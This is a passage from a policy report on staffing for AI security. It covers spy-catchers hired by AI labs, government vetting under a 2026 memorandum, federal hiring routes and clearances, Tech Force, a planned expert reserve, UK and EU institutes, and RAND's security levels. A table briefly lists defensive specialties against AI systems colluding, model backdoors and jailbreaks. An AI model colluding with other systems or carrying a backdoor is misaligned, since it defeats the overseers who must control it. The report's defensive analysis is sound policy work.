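These figures count filled posts, so they are weak evidence of a shortage. They show that demand has risen and that at least 71 people accepted jobs at the three companies in 2026. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that AI firms had "snapped up a lot of security talent" and that demand exceeded the supply of people with relevant experience. His firm probably benefits when clients believe this, but he is well placed to know. In Huxiu's retelling, he says that OpenAI and Anthropic still cannot find people, which is a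 much stronger claim. Supporting it would require data on how many posts stayed empty and for how long.

Revelio found that most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. According to Huxiu, the most senior corporate security chiefs can earn $1 million to $4 million a year, including shares. At $350,000 each, the middle of Revelio's range, Anthropic's 33 recruits would cost about $11.6 million a year in salaries, just over 1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop a frontier company from building a team this size. Smaller AI developers and government agencies would find these salaries much harder to pay.

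Companies can also buy advice from people they don't employ full-time. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency. These advisers can explain how foreign intelligence services operate and whom to call in Washington, but they won't do routine monitoring such as reviewing door records.

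### The proposal for government-backed vetting

Investigators would have less work if companies hired fewer spies. Companies can check an applicant's identity, references and court records, but they can't search intelligence agencies' files. They might find nothing suspicious about an applicant whose business partner the FBI has been watching for years.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, by early October. The partnerships may include help with personnel vetting, as well as sharing intelligence about threats, joint red-teaming and better protection for data centres.

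The memorandum does not say which employees the agencies would vet, by what standard, or whether someone who failed could appeal. In one workable scheme, the company would list the posts with access to weights or important methods and ask the people in them to consent to vetting. An agency would then check its records and tell the company whether it had concerns, and the company would decide what to do. The facility security officers whom Gekker and colleagues want AI companies to appoint could run the company's side of the process.

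Some security professionals favor stricter vetting. Michael Evanoff, a former assistant secretary of state who is now chief security officer at the camera maker Verkada, recommends that companies working on national security check applicants' backgrounds, finances, social connections and social media. He also recommends lie-detector tests where necessary and repeat financial checks after hiring. The repeat checks address Anthropic's worry about pressure on existing staff, since debts and sudden wealth can appear years after someone joins.

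#### Foreign-born researchers

Frontier AI companies recruit from all over the world, and government vetting usually takes account of foreign relatives, contacts and travel. A researcher born abroad has more of all three without having done anything wrong. If such people lose their jobs or access because of vetting meant to protect a company's secrets, some will take their skills elsewhere, perhaps to a foreign competitor.

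One conviction and one open case are far too few to show how well nationality predicts spying, though supporters of vetting can point out that Ding stole secrets for China's benefit and that Alfozan is a Saudi national. The woman at the gym approached an engineer who had grown up in California, and an applicant with a false identity can claim to be American. The New York Times found that the threat comes from Russia, the Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China. A company that concentrated on one nationality would miss many of these threats.

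False alarms would be a problem even with a good test. If a company had 5,000 employees, five of them spies, a check that caught four of the spies and wrongly flagged 2% of everyone else would flag about 104 people, of whom 100 would be innocent. If foreign connections triggered most of the flags, most of the innocent people flagged would be immigrants or have family abroad.

The usual remedy is to vet fewer people and to question those who are flagged rather than dismiss them. If only 300 employees can reach the weights, a 2% error rate produces about six false alarms, and an investigator can look into each one thoroughly. This works much less well for protecting training methods, because many more researchers know them.

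#### Discrimination law

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and immigration law limits when they can prefer citizens. Both make exceptions for some government requirements, such as security clearances for certain jobs. These exceptions probably wouldn't cover a company that volunteered for a partnership under the memorandum. If the company rejected an applicant after a vague warning from an agency, it might have to defend the decision in court without access to the agency's evidence.

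A company could reduce this risk by running the same checks on everyone in a given post and by judging people on their conduct, such as hiding a foreign payment, rather than their origin. Congress could also require vetting for specified posts, which would give employers a stronger legal basis for it. Deeks and Eichensehr want Congress to push both companies and the executive branch to improve their defences, which is much less specific than a vetting law.

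The same law may rule out some informal precautions. IANS reports that some companies have discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad because of the danger of honey traps. Such a rule would deny people a professional opportunity because of their sex, and it wouldn't protect women or married men, whom spies may also target. Sending employees in pairs would carry less legal risk and give better protection against spies.

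The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving applicants lie detector tests, though it allows some tests of employees whom a company reasonably suspects of theft or industrial espionage. It also lets the federal government test certain contractors' staff. An AI company therefore could not adopt all of Evanoff's list, even if its employees were willing.

#### Privacy and trust

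Vetting gathers details of people's debts, families and relationships, which a foreign intelligence service needs to identify potential recruits. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. If agencies kept the files and told companies only whether they had concerns, there would be fewer copies to steal. But employees would have trouble correcting mistakes that neither they nor their employers could see, so the scheme would need an independent appeals process.

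Employees may also fear that a company will use counterintelligence powers for other purposes. OpenAI dismissed three researchers on 1 October 2026. According to Huxiu's summary of foreign press reports, OpenAI's security team had opened the researchers' personal phones during a leak investigation and found chats with an outside researcher that used disappearing messages. The three deny leaking and wrote in an open letter that the dismissals were destroying the openness OpenAI once valued. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The deleted messages make it hard for outsiders to judge who is right.

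Whatever happened in that case, security teams have a practical reason to care about employees' trust. Google learned about the woman at the gym because its engineer volunteered the information, and he might have kept quiet if he had expected the security team to search his phone. A company could protect that trust and still investigate real spies by separating its search for spies from its search for people who talk to journalists, promising not to punish employees for reporting a contact, and letting an outsider review any search of a personal device.

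Companies and the government don't fully trust each other. Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*). A company that hands over its staff list and gets back only a few names, with no explanation, might soon stop cooperating.

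The government has also given up some of its capacity to prosecute technology theft. In 2023 it created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force for this purpose, which had charged 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The Trump administration has since disbanded it, according to six people cited by the New York Times. A White House official replied that the administration had taken enforcement and counterintelligence measures. The Justice Department announced a new task force on advanced AI in November 2026.

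Vetting would require skilled staff. If a company reviewed 2,000 employees a year and each review took ten hours, it would need about a dozen full-time staff, not counting the people needed to investigate any problems they found. Many of the best candidates for these jobs would come from the agencies that the company was asking for help. Vetting at those agencies is already slow enough to delay the government's own hiring.

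## Why governments struggle to hire AI security experts

A government that wants to vet AI companies' staff, test their models or respond to a theft needs its own experts. In the US, most of these experts work outside government, and federal agencies are badly placed to compete for them. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report by the legal think tank LawAI, examines how agencies could bring in outside experts within days or weeks of an emergency. It draws on interviews with people in government, industry, universities and non-profits, a study of federal hiring rules, and seven crisis scenarios developed with advice from AI security practitioners.

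In one of these crises, hackers steal the weights of a model that is good at biological design and spread them through dark-web forums. Intelligence agencies then notice several groups trying to download and run the model. The government would need people who could judge how dangerous the model was, suggest ways to limit its misuse and help other AI companies prevent similar thefts.

### Where the experts work

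LawAI sorts the experts a government might need into eight categories:

| Category | Typical work in a crisis |
| --- | --- |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Working out why a model behaves as it does, and controlling it |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Finding out what a model can do and where it fails |
| Multi-agent safety | Stopping AI systems from colluding or setting each other off |
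| Engineering and hardware | Monitoring computing power, shutting systems down |
| Adversarial defence | Securing weights, removing backdoors |
| Application security | Blocking jailbreaks and attacks through prompts |
| Data integrity and forensics | Tracing corrupted or sensitive training data |
| Systems safety and governance | Checking a company's controls against standards |

These categories cover much more than protecting AI systems from theft, which falls mainly under adversarial defence, but they leave out guards, shielding specialists and counterintelligence officers. An agency that based its hiring on the list would be well prepared for a misbehaving model but less prepared for insider threats, such as an engineer who takes a bribe.

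LawAI concludes that the overwhelming majority of AI technical expertise is outside the federal government. Frontier companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which one interviewee called the government's leading group for assessing AI, had just over 20 staff in 2025. However, nobody has a full list of experts inside or outside government. LawAI relied on public information and officials willing to talk, and it could not estimate how many people the National Security Agency (NSA) employs on AI.

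The conclusion is most convincing when applied to experts on frontier models, because only a few companies build such models. It is weaker for cybersecurity, where LawAI itself says the government has a strong pool of talent. One interviewee said the cyber agencies were acutely short of people who could manage projects involving both AI and cybersecurity. Another thought the Department of Energy's national laboratories were less understaffed than other agencies and had more expertise than people realised.

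### Three ways into a federal agency

To fill an ordinary job, a federal agency must advertise it publicly and formally compare the applicants. LawAI found three legal ways to avoid these steps that suit short emergency appointments.

| | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Expert or consultant appointment | Schedule A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can come | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, after 90 days there | Recognised experts from any employer, or none | Varies by clause; most clauses admit company staff |
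| Whom it excludes | Company employees and independent researchers | Nobody because of their employer | Under some clauses, anyone outside academia |
| Work they cannot do | Supervise federal staff | Supervise federal staff, do regular employees' work or cover staff shortages | Fewer limits |
| Who pays | The agency, the home employer or both | The agency, up to about $163,000 a year, unless the expert waives pay | The agency, on the ordinary federal scale |
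| Time limit | Two years, extendable to four | None for occasional work | Varies; some clauses allow only 30 to 60 or 130 days a year |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow an expert from another organisation. It is attractive because the lender can keep paying the expert's salary, and a foundation can cover the lender's costs. An agency could probably use it to borrow a model tester from METR or a university researcher who studies attacks on AI. It could not borrow an engineer from Anthropic or Google, because the law excludes for-profit companies. OpenAI has both non-profit and for-profit parts, so whether its staff qualify may depend on which part employs them.

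A lender can also end the arrangement at any time. A university might agree in a quiet year to lend its best specialist, then refuse in a crisis because it needs the same person. One expert told LawAI that academics can struggle to get leave for government service even in ordinary times.

A company engineer therefore has to use one of the other two routes. Almost anyone can receive an expert appointment, but the ban on doing regular employees' work is awkward in an emergency. If an agency has four analysts who test AI models and suddenly needs eight, it cannot use expert appointments to add four more people in the same job. It would have to define a separate task for each newcomer, and internal checks on those tasks could delay the appointment. Schedule A, a collection of exceptions to the normal hiring rules, includes one for a "critical hiring need" that gives the agency more freedom in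 assigning work. But the agency must pay the full salary, and the engineer cannot waive it.

Agencies can avoid some of these restrictions by hiring a contractor instead. LawAI suggests keeping experts on "zero-hour" contracts, under which they would work only when called. A new contract open to several suppliers takes a long time to set up, so this helps only if the agency starts before a crisis.

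### Salaries and shares

The pay limit for an expert appointment was about $163,000 in 2025, roughly half the $320,000 minimum Anthropic advertised for a hardware attacker. Over a three-month assignment, the difference in base salary would be about $39,000. Many engineers at that level could afford to lose that much once, and those who waived their federal pay could keep their company salary. Low pay is a much bigger obstacle to a permanent job, where they would lose at least $157,000 a year and any new shares.

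For a short appointment, the engineer's existing shares may be a bigger problem. Federal law generally bars employees from working on matters in which they have a financial stake. An engineer with $2 million in OpenAI shares generally could not advise on whether to restrict an OpenAI model, and might also gain from restrictions on its rivals. The usual remedy is to sell the shares, but few people would do that for a month of government work. Other rules apply after the job ends and might limit the engineer's later work for the company.

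Agencies can reduce the problem by appointing experts as special government employees, who serve no more than 130 days a year and face somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules. LawAI argues that short appointments also leave less opportunity to abuse a position. That is true of routine advice, but in a crisis a single recommendation to shut down a competitor's model could be worth billions.

### How long a company engineer would wait

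Suppose an agency wants to hire an engineer who is a US citizen but has no security clearance. According to LawAI, hiring normally takes three to six months, and a top-secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes six months to over a year. LawAI doesn't say how long it takes to resolve a conflict of interest over shares, so the example below assumes one to two months.

| Step | Faster case | Slower case |
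| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | 3 months | 6 months |
| Conflict over shares | 1 month | 2 months |
| Top-secret clearance | 6 months | 12 months or more |
| Total, one step after another | 10 months | 20 months or more |
| Total, with steps in parallel | 7 months | 13 months or more |

In the parallel version, the agency first spends a month choosing the engineer, because it will not sponsor a clearance for somebody it has not selected. The rest of the hiring, the review of shares and the clearance then happen at the same time. This saves three to seven months, but the engineer would still arrive far too late to help with the stolen biology model.

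Running the steps in parallel also changes which reforms are useful. Cutting the hiring time from six months to three brings the engineer in three months earlier if the steps run one after another, but it saves no time if they run in parallel, because the engineer still has to wait for the clearance.

The estimate of three to six months for hiring may be too pessimistic for this engineer. LawAI quotes it from the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that was describing loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which company staff cannot use. In its own comparison, LawAI says that Schedule A hiring takes weeks or months and that an expert appointment could conceivably be fast. If so, the clearance accounts for even more of the delay.

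An agency could shorten the wait by giving the engineer work that needs only a secret-level clearance, which takes several months, or by granting temporary access while investigators finish their checks. LawAI recommends that agencies use temporary clearances more widely and accept each other's clearance decisions. It also suggests treating past drug use more flexibly, since the current standards deter or disqualify some candidates, particularly in Silicon Valley. Hiring and clearing people before a crisis would be the most effective change. All three legal routes generally allow occasional work, so an engineer who had already passed the checks could start within days.

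None of this helps people who are not US citizens, because they cannot get a clearance. LawAI notes that most people in the US with a PhD-level background in AI were born abroad. Some have since become citizens, so the share who are ineligible is smaller, but it is still large.

### The June 2026 directives

In June 2026, the White House gave federal agencies a lot of new AI security work. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June and, on 5 June, NSPM-11, the national security memorandum that offered companies help with vetting. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains how the two documents divide the work. Horizon runs fellowships that place experts in government, so it has an interest in showing that agencies need more experts, but its list of tasks closely follows the documents.

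| Body | Main tasks | What is known about its staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA | Decides which models count as "covered frontier models"; works with companies to protect their technology | Numbers are secret; among the government's strongest in technical cyber skills |
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws; co-leads a test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for sharing models before release | No public count; little AI security work before 2026 |
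| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Orders civilian agencies to improve their defences; helps infrastructure operators get security tools; co-leads the test of cyber abilities | Lost about a third of its staff in a year; on its third acting director |
| CAISI | No direct task; its parent body, NIST, advises on the test and the voluntary scheme | Just over 20 in 2025 |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises on nearly every part of the order | A few dozen; some AI staff left around June |
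| Department of Energy | Commissions secure computing facilities and an AI test range | 17 national laboratories; no count of AI security staff |

The deadlines left almost no time to recruit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 July as the date for setting up the clearinghouse and 1 August for the test of cyber abilities and the voluntary scheme. At the usual hiring pace given by LawAI, an expert whom an agency began hiring on the day of the order would have started in September at the earliest. If the expert also needed a top-secret clearance, the process would last until January 2027, even with hiring and clearance running at the same time. The agencies therefore had to meet their deadlines mostly with people they already employed or could borrow.

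The division of work also doesn't match known expertise very well. CAISI already tests models and has agreements with frontier developers, yet it got no task of its own. Treasury had hardly worked on AI security before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and now leads the clearinghouse. FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (2026) reports that one Treasury division was recruiting ordinary IT professionals in November. This suggests that at least part of the department has had to rebuild its technical staff, though it doesn't show whether the clearinghouse is short of people.

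OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that a civilian agency should run the evaluations instead of the NSA. This choice also matters for hiring, though Horizon presents it as a debate about intelligence agencies. The order classifies the test of cyber abilities, so everyone who works on its details needs a clearance. If the test were unclassified, CAISI could use foreign researchers and people who had not yet passed their checks, although publishing too much about dangerous abilities would also be risky.

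The NSA has found one way to get experts quickly. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes how cleared Anthropic engineers work with the agency to evaluate and protect commercial frontier models. This gives the NSA current knowledge without adding permanent salaries. But it makes the agency depend on a company whose models it may have to judge, and rival developers could fairly ask what Anthropic's engineers learn about competing systems.

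CISA has to rebuild its workforce while taking on more work. Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026), which retells a story from The Washington Sun, reports that more than a thousand people left the agency. Those departures resulted from the administration's deliberate cuts to the federal workforce, not from a shortage of candidates, so the number of vacancies at CISA would be a poor measure of how many qualified people want to work there.

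More government bodies may soon be looking for the same experts. The Justice Department's new AI task force will work with a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). LawAI warned in 2025 that agencies could end up competing for the same few people in a crisis because they had no shared, up-to-date record of who was available.

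### Tech Force after a year

Tech Force is the government's main scheme for recruiting technologists. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, launched it in December 2025. It brings in people early in their careers, usually for two years. The June order (Federal Register, 2026) required OPM to expand its recruitment of cybersecurity specialists through the scheme within 60 days.

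Tech Force aimed for 1,000 people in its first group. According to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), OPM began offering candidates to agencies in about April. By May it had hired roughly 200, but only 10 had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500 by 17 November. At that rate of nearly 90 new starters a month, Tech Force would reach 1,000 in about May 2027.

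Of the 200 recruits in the May figures, 190 had been chosen but had not started, which suggests that finding people was not the main obstacle. The Department of Energy's chief information officer blamed the lengthy process of bringing in new staff. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's programme for approving cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult. His agency then temporarily put him on leave. OPM says that agencies are "hungry for this talent" and that it will reach its goal.

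Even 1,000 recruits would not solve this problem. FedScoop does not report how many of the 500 recruited so far work on security, let alone on protecting AI. People early in their careers also rarely have the years of experience that employers want for firmware or counterintelligence work. The 500 recruits are only about half the number of people who left CISA.

OPM has nonetheless made junior hiring a priority across the government. Its August guidance set a goal that at least 33% of outside recruits be early in their careers (Newhouse (2026), *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). This could produce experienced staff in the 2030s if enough of them stay. A bill introduced in the House in November would give Tech Force members and other technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse (2026), *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent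 jobs*).

OPM is also creating versions for particular departments. It started one for NASA in March, and *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) describes a Pentagon version that will recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data. Most of them will presumably help the military use AI, and their jobs will not necessarily involve protecting AI models.

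### The planned reserve

NSPM-11 told OPM to create an AI National Security Strategic Reserve for experienced people who will not leave their companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as a group of "top non-governmental experts", whom agencies could call on when needed. LawAI had proposed a similar national reserve the year before, made up of experts who would pass security checks in advance, train together and have job protection like that of military reservists.

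Six months later, the Reserve has not publicly opened. On 1 December 2026, OPM briefly published a draft recruitment website. A spokesperson said staff had posted it by mistake. According to Dagens, the draft invited technology workers to advise the Defense Department in emergencies while keeping their jobs. Applicants had to be US citizens with security clearances and would probably become special government employees. OPM was still working out the conflict-of-interest rules.

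If the draft means that applicants must already hold a clearance, the Reserve could start quickly but would exclude most engineers who have spent their careers at AI companies. It would mainly attract former officials and defence contractor staff, whom the government can already reach fairly easily. If OPM will sponsor clearances for new people, the pool would be much larger, but most of the new people could not work on classified matters until well into 2027.

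Officials also said that reservists would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. The rule is sensible, but if someone stole an OpenAI model, it would exclude the reservists from OpenAI, who would know the most about the model. OpenAI could still send them to help as its own employees, but then they would represent the company. Reservists from Google or Anthropic could advise instead, but they would know less about the model and might own shares in one of OpenAI's competitors.

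The Army has already faced this problem and has made technology executives part-time officers in a unit called Detachment 201, beginning with people such as the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* that ethics watchdogs questioned the arrangement when more executives joined in June. Small Wars Journal calls the Reserve "novel and untested", which is fair for a group of AI experts on call, but the government has some experience with the conflicts of interest it will create.

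A reserve also relies on companies releasing staff when they most need them. Suppose a reserve has ten people from each of six AI companies, and an attack hits all six. Each company would want to keep its ten people, while the government would want all 60 in Washington. LawAI expects this conflict and recommends employment protection, which would stop a company from dismissing reservists but would not help it cope with their absence.

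### Britain and the EU

Britain has fewer formal obstacles for foreign experts. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page says it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical posts, although non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Technical applicants usually submit a CV and short statement, take skills tests and have two to four interviews. The institute began as a government taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, and many of its staff came from leading companies and universities.

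The institute can also pay technical staff more than the usual civil service rate by adding an allowance. According to its 2025 advertisements, most offers fell between £65,000 and £145,000. The top of that range was worth about $190,000, more than the limit for a US expert appointment but far below Anthropic's advertised salaries. The institute had roughly 100 technical staff in 2025, about five times as many people as CAISI had in total, even though the UK is a smaller country. This comparison excludes US technical staff at the NSA and the national laboratories.

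Unlike the British institute, the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces rules on general-purpose AI models as well as studying their risks, so it employs lawyers, economists and policy staff alongside engineers. The Commission said in 2024 that the office would have more than 140 people. The office recruited its first technology specialists on temporary contracts, using the pay scale for all EU institutions, and applicants generally had to be EU citizens. It therefore has less freedom than the British institute over pay and nationality, though it can recruit from 27 countries.

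These examples suggest that a government can attract technical staff without matching company salaries if it offers interesting work and hires reasonably quickly. They are weaker evidence that it could recruit counterintelligence officers or engineers to secure data centres. Researchers who accept a lower salary to study models at the British institute can publish their work and use models from several companies, while people who guard classified systems get neither benefit.

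### The case against large permanent staffs

LawAI considers it unrealistic for the government to hire hundreds of permanent experts instead of organising a reserve, partly because competitive salaries would cost too much. The cost depends on whom the government wants to hire. A team of 300 people at $400,000 each would cost $120 million a year in salaries, which is a small amount for national security. Leading AI researchers can earn millions, and 300 people at $5 million each would cost $1.5 billion. For most security engineers, the total cost is therefore a smaller obstacle than the legal limits on federal pay, which Congress could raise.

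LawAI also argues that permanent staff would fall behind, because AI changes quickly and the people who know it best work on the newest models. An engineer who left a frontier company in 2024 would know little about how it trains models now. This is a good argument for borrowing model experts, but it applies much less to people who investigate spies, shield rooms or inspect hardware, because their skills last longer and many of them learned their trade in government. Agencies could lose fewer of the people they train to AI companies by paying them better.

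Permanent posts are also less flexible than a reserve. If an agency hired 100 specialists in AI-enabled hacking and the next emergency involved biology, many of them would have the wrong skills. A reserve drawn from many fields would let the agency call up different people for each emergency, provided the organisers had anticipated a wide enough range of skills.

These arguments are about emergencies, and LawAI explicitly does not address the staff needed to prevent them. Much of the work in the June directives is continuous. Treasury's clearinghouse has to deal with new software flaws every day, and the NSA must decide whether each new model is powerful enough to count as covered. Part-time advisers with other jobs could not handle either task. Dagens reports that Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists likewise regards outside advisers as a "band aid" that cannot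 be the government's only answer.

Even a reserve needs some permanent experts to decide whom to call, explain the problem, check the advice and turn it into an official decision. LawAI found that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge specialists, and it recommends paying for recruiters who understand the field. A few dozen permanent experts across the main agencies would cost little, and they could start looking for reservists now, while there is still time to wait for security clearances.

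## The case that policy roles are the bottleneck

Policy work includes checking outside advice and turning it into official decisions, as well as turning security knowledge into research, standards, laws or company rules. In August 2024, Nevo told 80,000 Hours that developing sound security policy was "a really key bottleneck at the moment for a lot of different organisations", including governments, think tanks and AI companies.

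Nevo was recruiting for both technical and policy jobs at RAND at the time, and said in the same answer that the field had an enormous need for people who understand cyber and physical security. The remark is good evidence that some employers wanted more policy staff than they had, but weaker evidence that a lack of such staff limits how well the whole industry protects its models.

### What people in policy roles do

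Red-teaming is an example, because a company can easily pay for a test that proves nothing. Half an hour of attacks shows little about whether a company could keep Russia out for the next five years. A think-tank researcher might work out how to make such a test fair. Nevo suggests making up for the testers' smaller budget by giving them login credentials, as if they had stolen them, a description of the defences, and a few cards that each get them past one barrier, as if they had found an unreported flaw. The company then can't dismiss a successful attack by arguing that a real spy would have had no cards.

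A standards writer would turn this idea into rules that an auditor can check, for example on how many cards the testers get, how long they have, and whether the company's security team may know about the test. Nevo thinks the team should not know. An adviser to legislators or officials would try to get the test required and explain what it would cost. A policy lead inside an AI company would write it into the company's own rules and persuade engineers and executives to accept it. A grantmaker might have paid for the original research.

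| Role | Typical employers | Published evidence about hiring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Think-tank researcher | RAND, IAPS | Chaver says these groups can take on more people |
| Standards writer | SL5 task force, NIST | Chaver lists them among the scarcest |
| Adviser to legislators or officials | Agencies, legislatures, think tanks | 80,000 Hours says few can translate between AI technology and law |
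| Policy lead in a company | Frontier AI companies | Nevo said in 2024 that companies lacked them |
| Grantmaker | Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy | 80,000 Hours calls these jobs hard to fill |

None of these sources gives the number of vacancies, the number of applicants or the time it takes to fill a post.

Some of these people have little power over the outcome. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for new models, but the company's leadership can reject its advice, and a better-staffed policy team would not change that.

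### The argument

The argument that policy roles are the bottleneck has four premises:

1. Companies will not pay for the highest level of security by themselves.
2. Standards or partnerships with government therefore have to bring it about.
3. Writing these takes people who understand security, AI and government.
4. Such people are few and take a long time to train.

If all four are true, hiring more policy staff could do more for security than hiring the same number of engineers.

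### Whether companies will pay

Gekker and colleagues argue that each extra layer of protection costs more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the country rather than the company. Suppose SL5 would cost a company $1 billion and remove a 10% chance of having its best model stolen. If the theft would cost the company $3 billion, the protection is worth only $300 million to the company, so the company won't buy it. If the theft would also do $20 billion of harm to everyone else, the protection is worth $2.3 billion in total, and society is worse off without it.

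The companies' own rules support this premise even for SL4, one level below the top. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 would probably be necessary for models that could replace top weapons specialists or automate AI research. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" it alone. If private companies could reach SL4 within a few years, as Gekker and colleagues think, cost and competition are bigger obstacles than technology.

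However, AI companies do spend a lot on security without being forced to, as OpenAI's sprint and the recent hiring of spy-catchers show. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic also plans to fund "moonshot" research on stopping the best-resourced attackers. The premise is convincing for SL5 and plausible for SL4, but the market does pay for some security.

### What a standard can change

A voluntary standard helps because it lets a government say exactly what it will pay for or require. The standard alone would not make SL5 worth buying, since the company in the example above would still have to spend $1 billion to gain $300 million. If the government paid $800 million of the cost, the company would spend $200 million and have a net gain of $100 million.

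Gekker and colleagues suggest several ways to give companies more reason to invest in security, including tax incentives, government contracts for companies that reach a given security level, and minimum requirements for all competitors. Contracts for partnerships of this kind often last more than 20 years, so they need money from legislators and the attention of senior officials, as well as people who can draft them.

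The premise also leaves out cheaper technology. If a startup cut the price of SL5 to $200 million, the company in the example would buy it without a subsidy or a law. 80,000 Hours encourages security experts to found companies partly because regulation alone can't force better practices. But Chaver warns that the products customers will buy today can be far from SL5-level protection, so a startup might fail before it can develop that protection.

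### Who can write the rules

Drafting the SL5 standard requires broad technical knowledge. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues cites RAND's 2024 study alongside US government documents on computer controls, classified networks, shielded rooms and encryption hardware, including a 1992 laboratory standard for testing stray signals. Someone has to decide which of these rules make sense in an AI data center.

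Gekker and colleagues want standards to contain measurable requirements, such as how quickly monitoring must detect an attack and how many false alarms are acceptable. They also point out that only a fraction of attacks are published. People who write standards therefore need information from intelligence agencies and large companies, which will share it only with people they trust.

The work may not be so specialised. Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified to Congress that new AI capabilities do not require new security practices, since access controls, penetration testing and continuous monitoring are basic to all cybersecurity. The forum's members would have to follow any new standard, so they have an interest in keeping it familiar, but the SL5 draft's long list of existing documents partly supports the claim. An experienced writer of ordinary security standards could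 probably handle much of the work at SL2 or SL3, while SL5 needs more knowledge of AI and of state intelligence services.

A team can also combine skills that no single person has. Gekker and colleagues divided their agenda among specialists, who each wrote about a familiar area, and a few lead authors combined the pieces. Nevo told RAND that bringing together people from technology, national security and policy is a key part of its AI security centre's role. Someone still has to understand all the specialists well enough to notice when their advice conflicts. If one such person per team is enough, the field needs fewer of them than the argument implies.

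The evidence that people with both security and policy expertise are scarce is mostly informal. Of the 14 participants in Gekker and colleagues' workshop, three combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI with expertise in AI policy and national security. The organisers chose experienced people, largely from their own networks, so the proportion is weak evidence about the wider field. Only five of the 30 experts they invited to an initial interview took part, but busy people may decline an interview for many reasons.

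Nobody appears to have measured how long it takes to train a security policy expert. In 2024, RAND advertised for a mid-career or senior analyst in AI and information security. If such a post requires eight years in security and two in government, a beginner would need ten years to qualify, while an experienced security engineer might need only two. So the premise that training is slow is much more convincing for beginners than for people changing careers.

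### How RAND's levels entered company rules

The best example of policy research influencing companies is RAND's scale of security levels, which six authors published in 2024. According to Chaver, it became a voluntary industry standard and appears in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a recommended security level for each dangerous capability and described it as the minimum the whole field should apply. The company also weighs protection against harm to innovation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes the company's judgement that, for one kind of risk, higher levels were "likely not warranted".

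In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised its security requirement for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+". According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. RAND's scale puts protection against insiders and criminal syndicates at SL3, so Google DeepMind has kept RAND's numbering but changed some of what the levels cover.

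Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy presented SL4 as a standard Anthropic would meet itself before reaching certain capabilities. The policy also implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not provide adequate protections, although a footnote allowed an exception if competitors did less. In February 2026, Anthropic made SL4 a recommendation for the industry and dropped the promise to pause, but kept its existing protections.

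These changes suggest that a small team can have a lot of influence. Within two years, leading companies were using a scale devised by six people to describe their own security. That influence may grow, because company safety policies have, according to Williams and Freund, served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

But adopting RAND's vocabulary is much easier than adopting its defences. Google DeepMind left out the specific measures, and Anthropic made SL4 depend on what others do. More policy researchers might not have changed either decision, because both companies already knew what RAND recommended.

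In another example from Chaver, IAPS publicly promoted the idea of verifying where AI chips are, the Trump administration mentioned it in its AI Action Plan, and Nvidia later developed it as a product feature. Nvidia already had the engineers to build it, but many other policy proposals lack engineers to carry them out.

### The "AI Security Priorities" exercise

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts what would do most for AI security. They began with five interviews, which helped them list 60 possible projects. The 14 workshop participants (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts then estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers searched for existing work on each one.

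The cost-effectiveness score is a project's average importance divided by its average effort and by the number of existing efforts plus one. A project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 4 would score 10 if there were no existing efforts and 2.5 if there were three. The count omits secret work, so projects that governments are already pursuing may look more neglected than they are.

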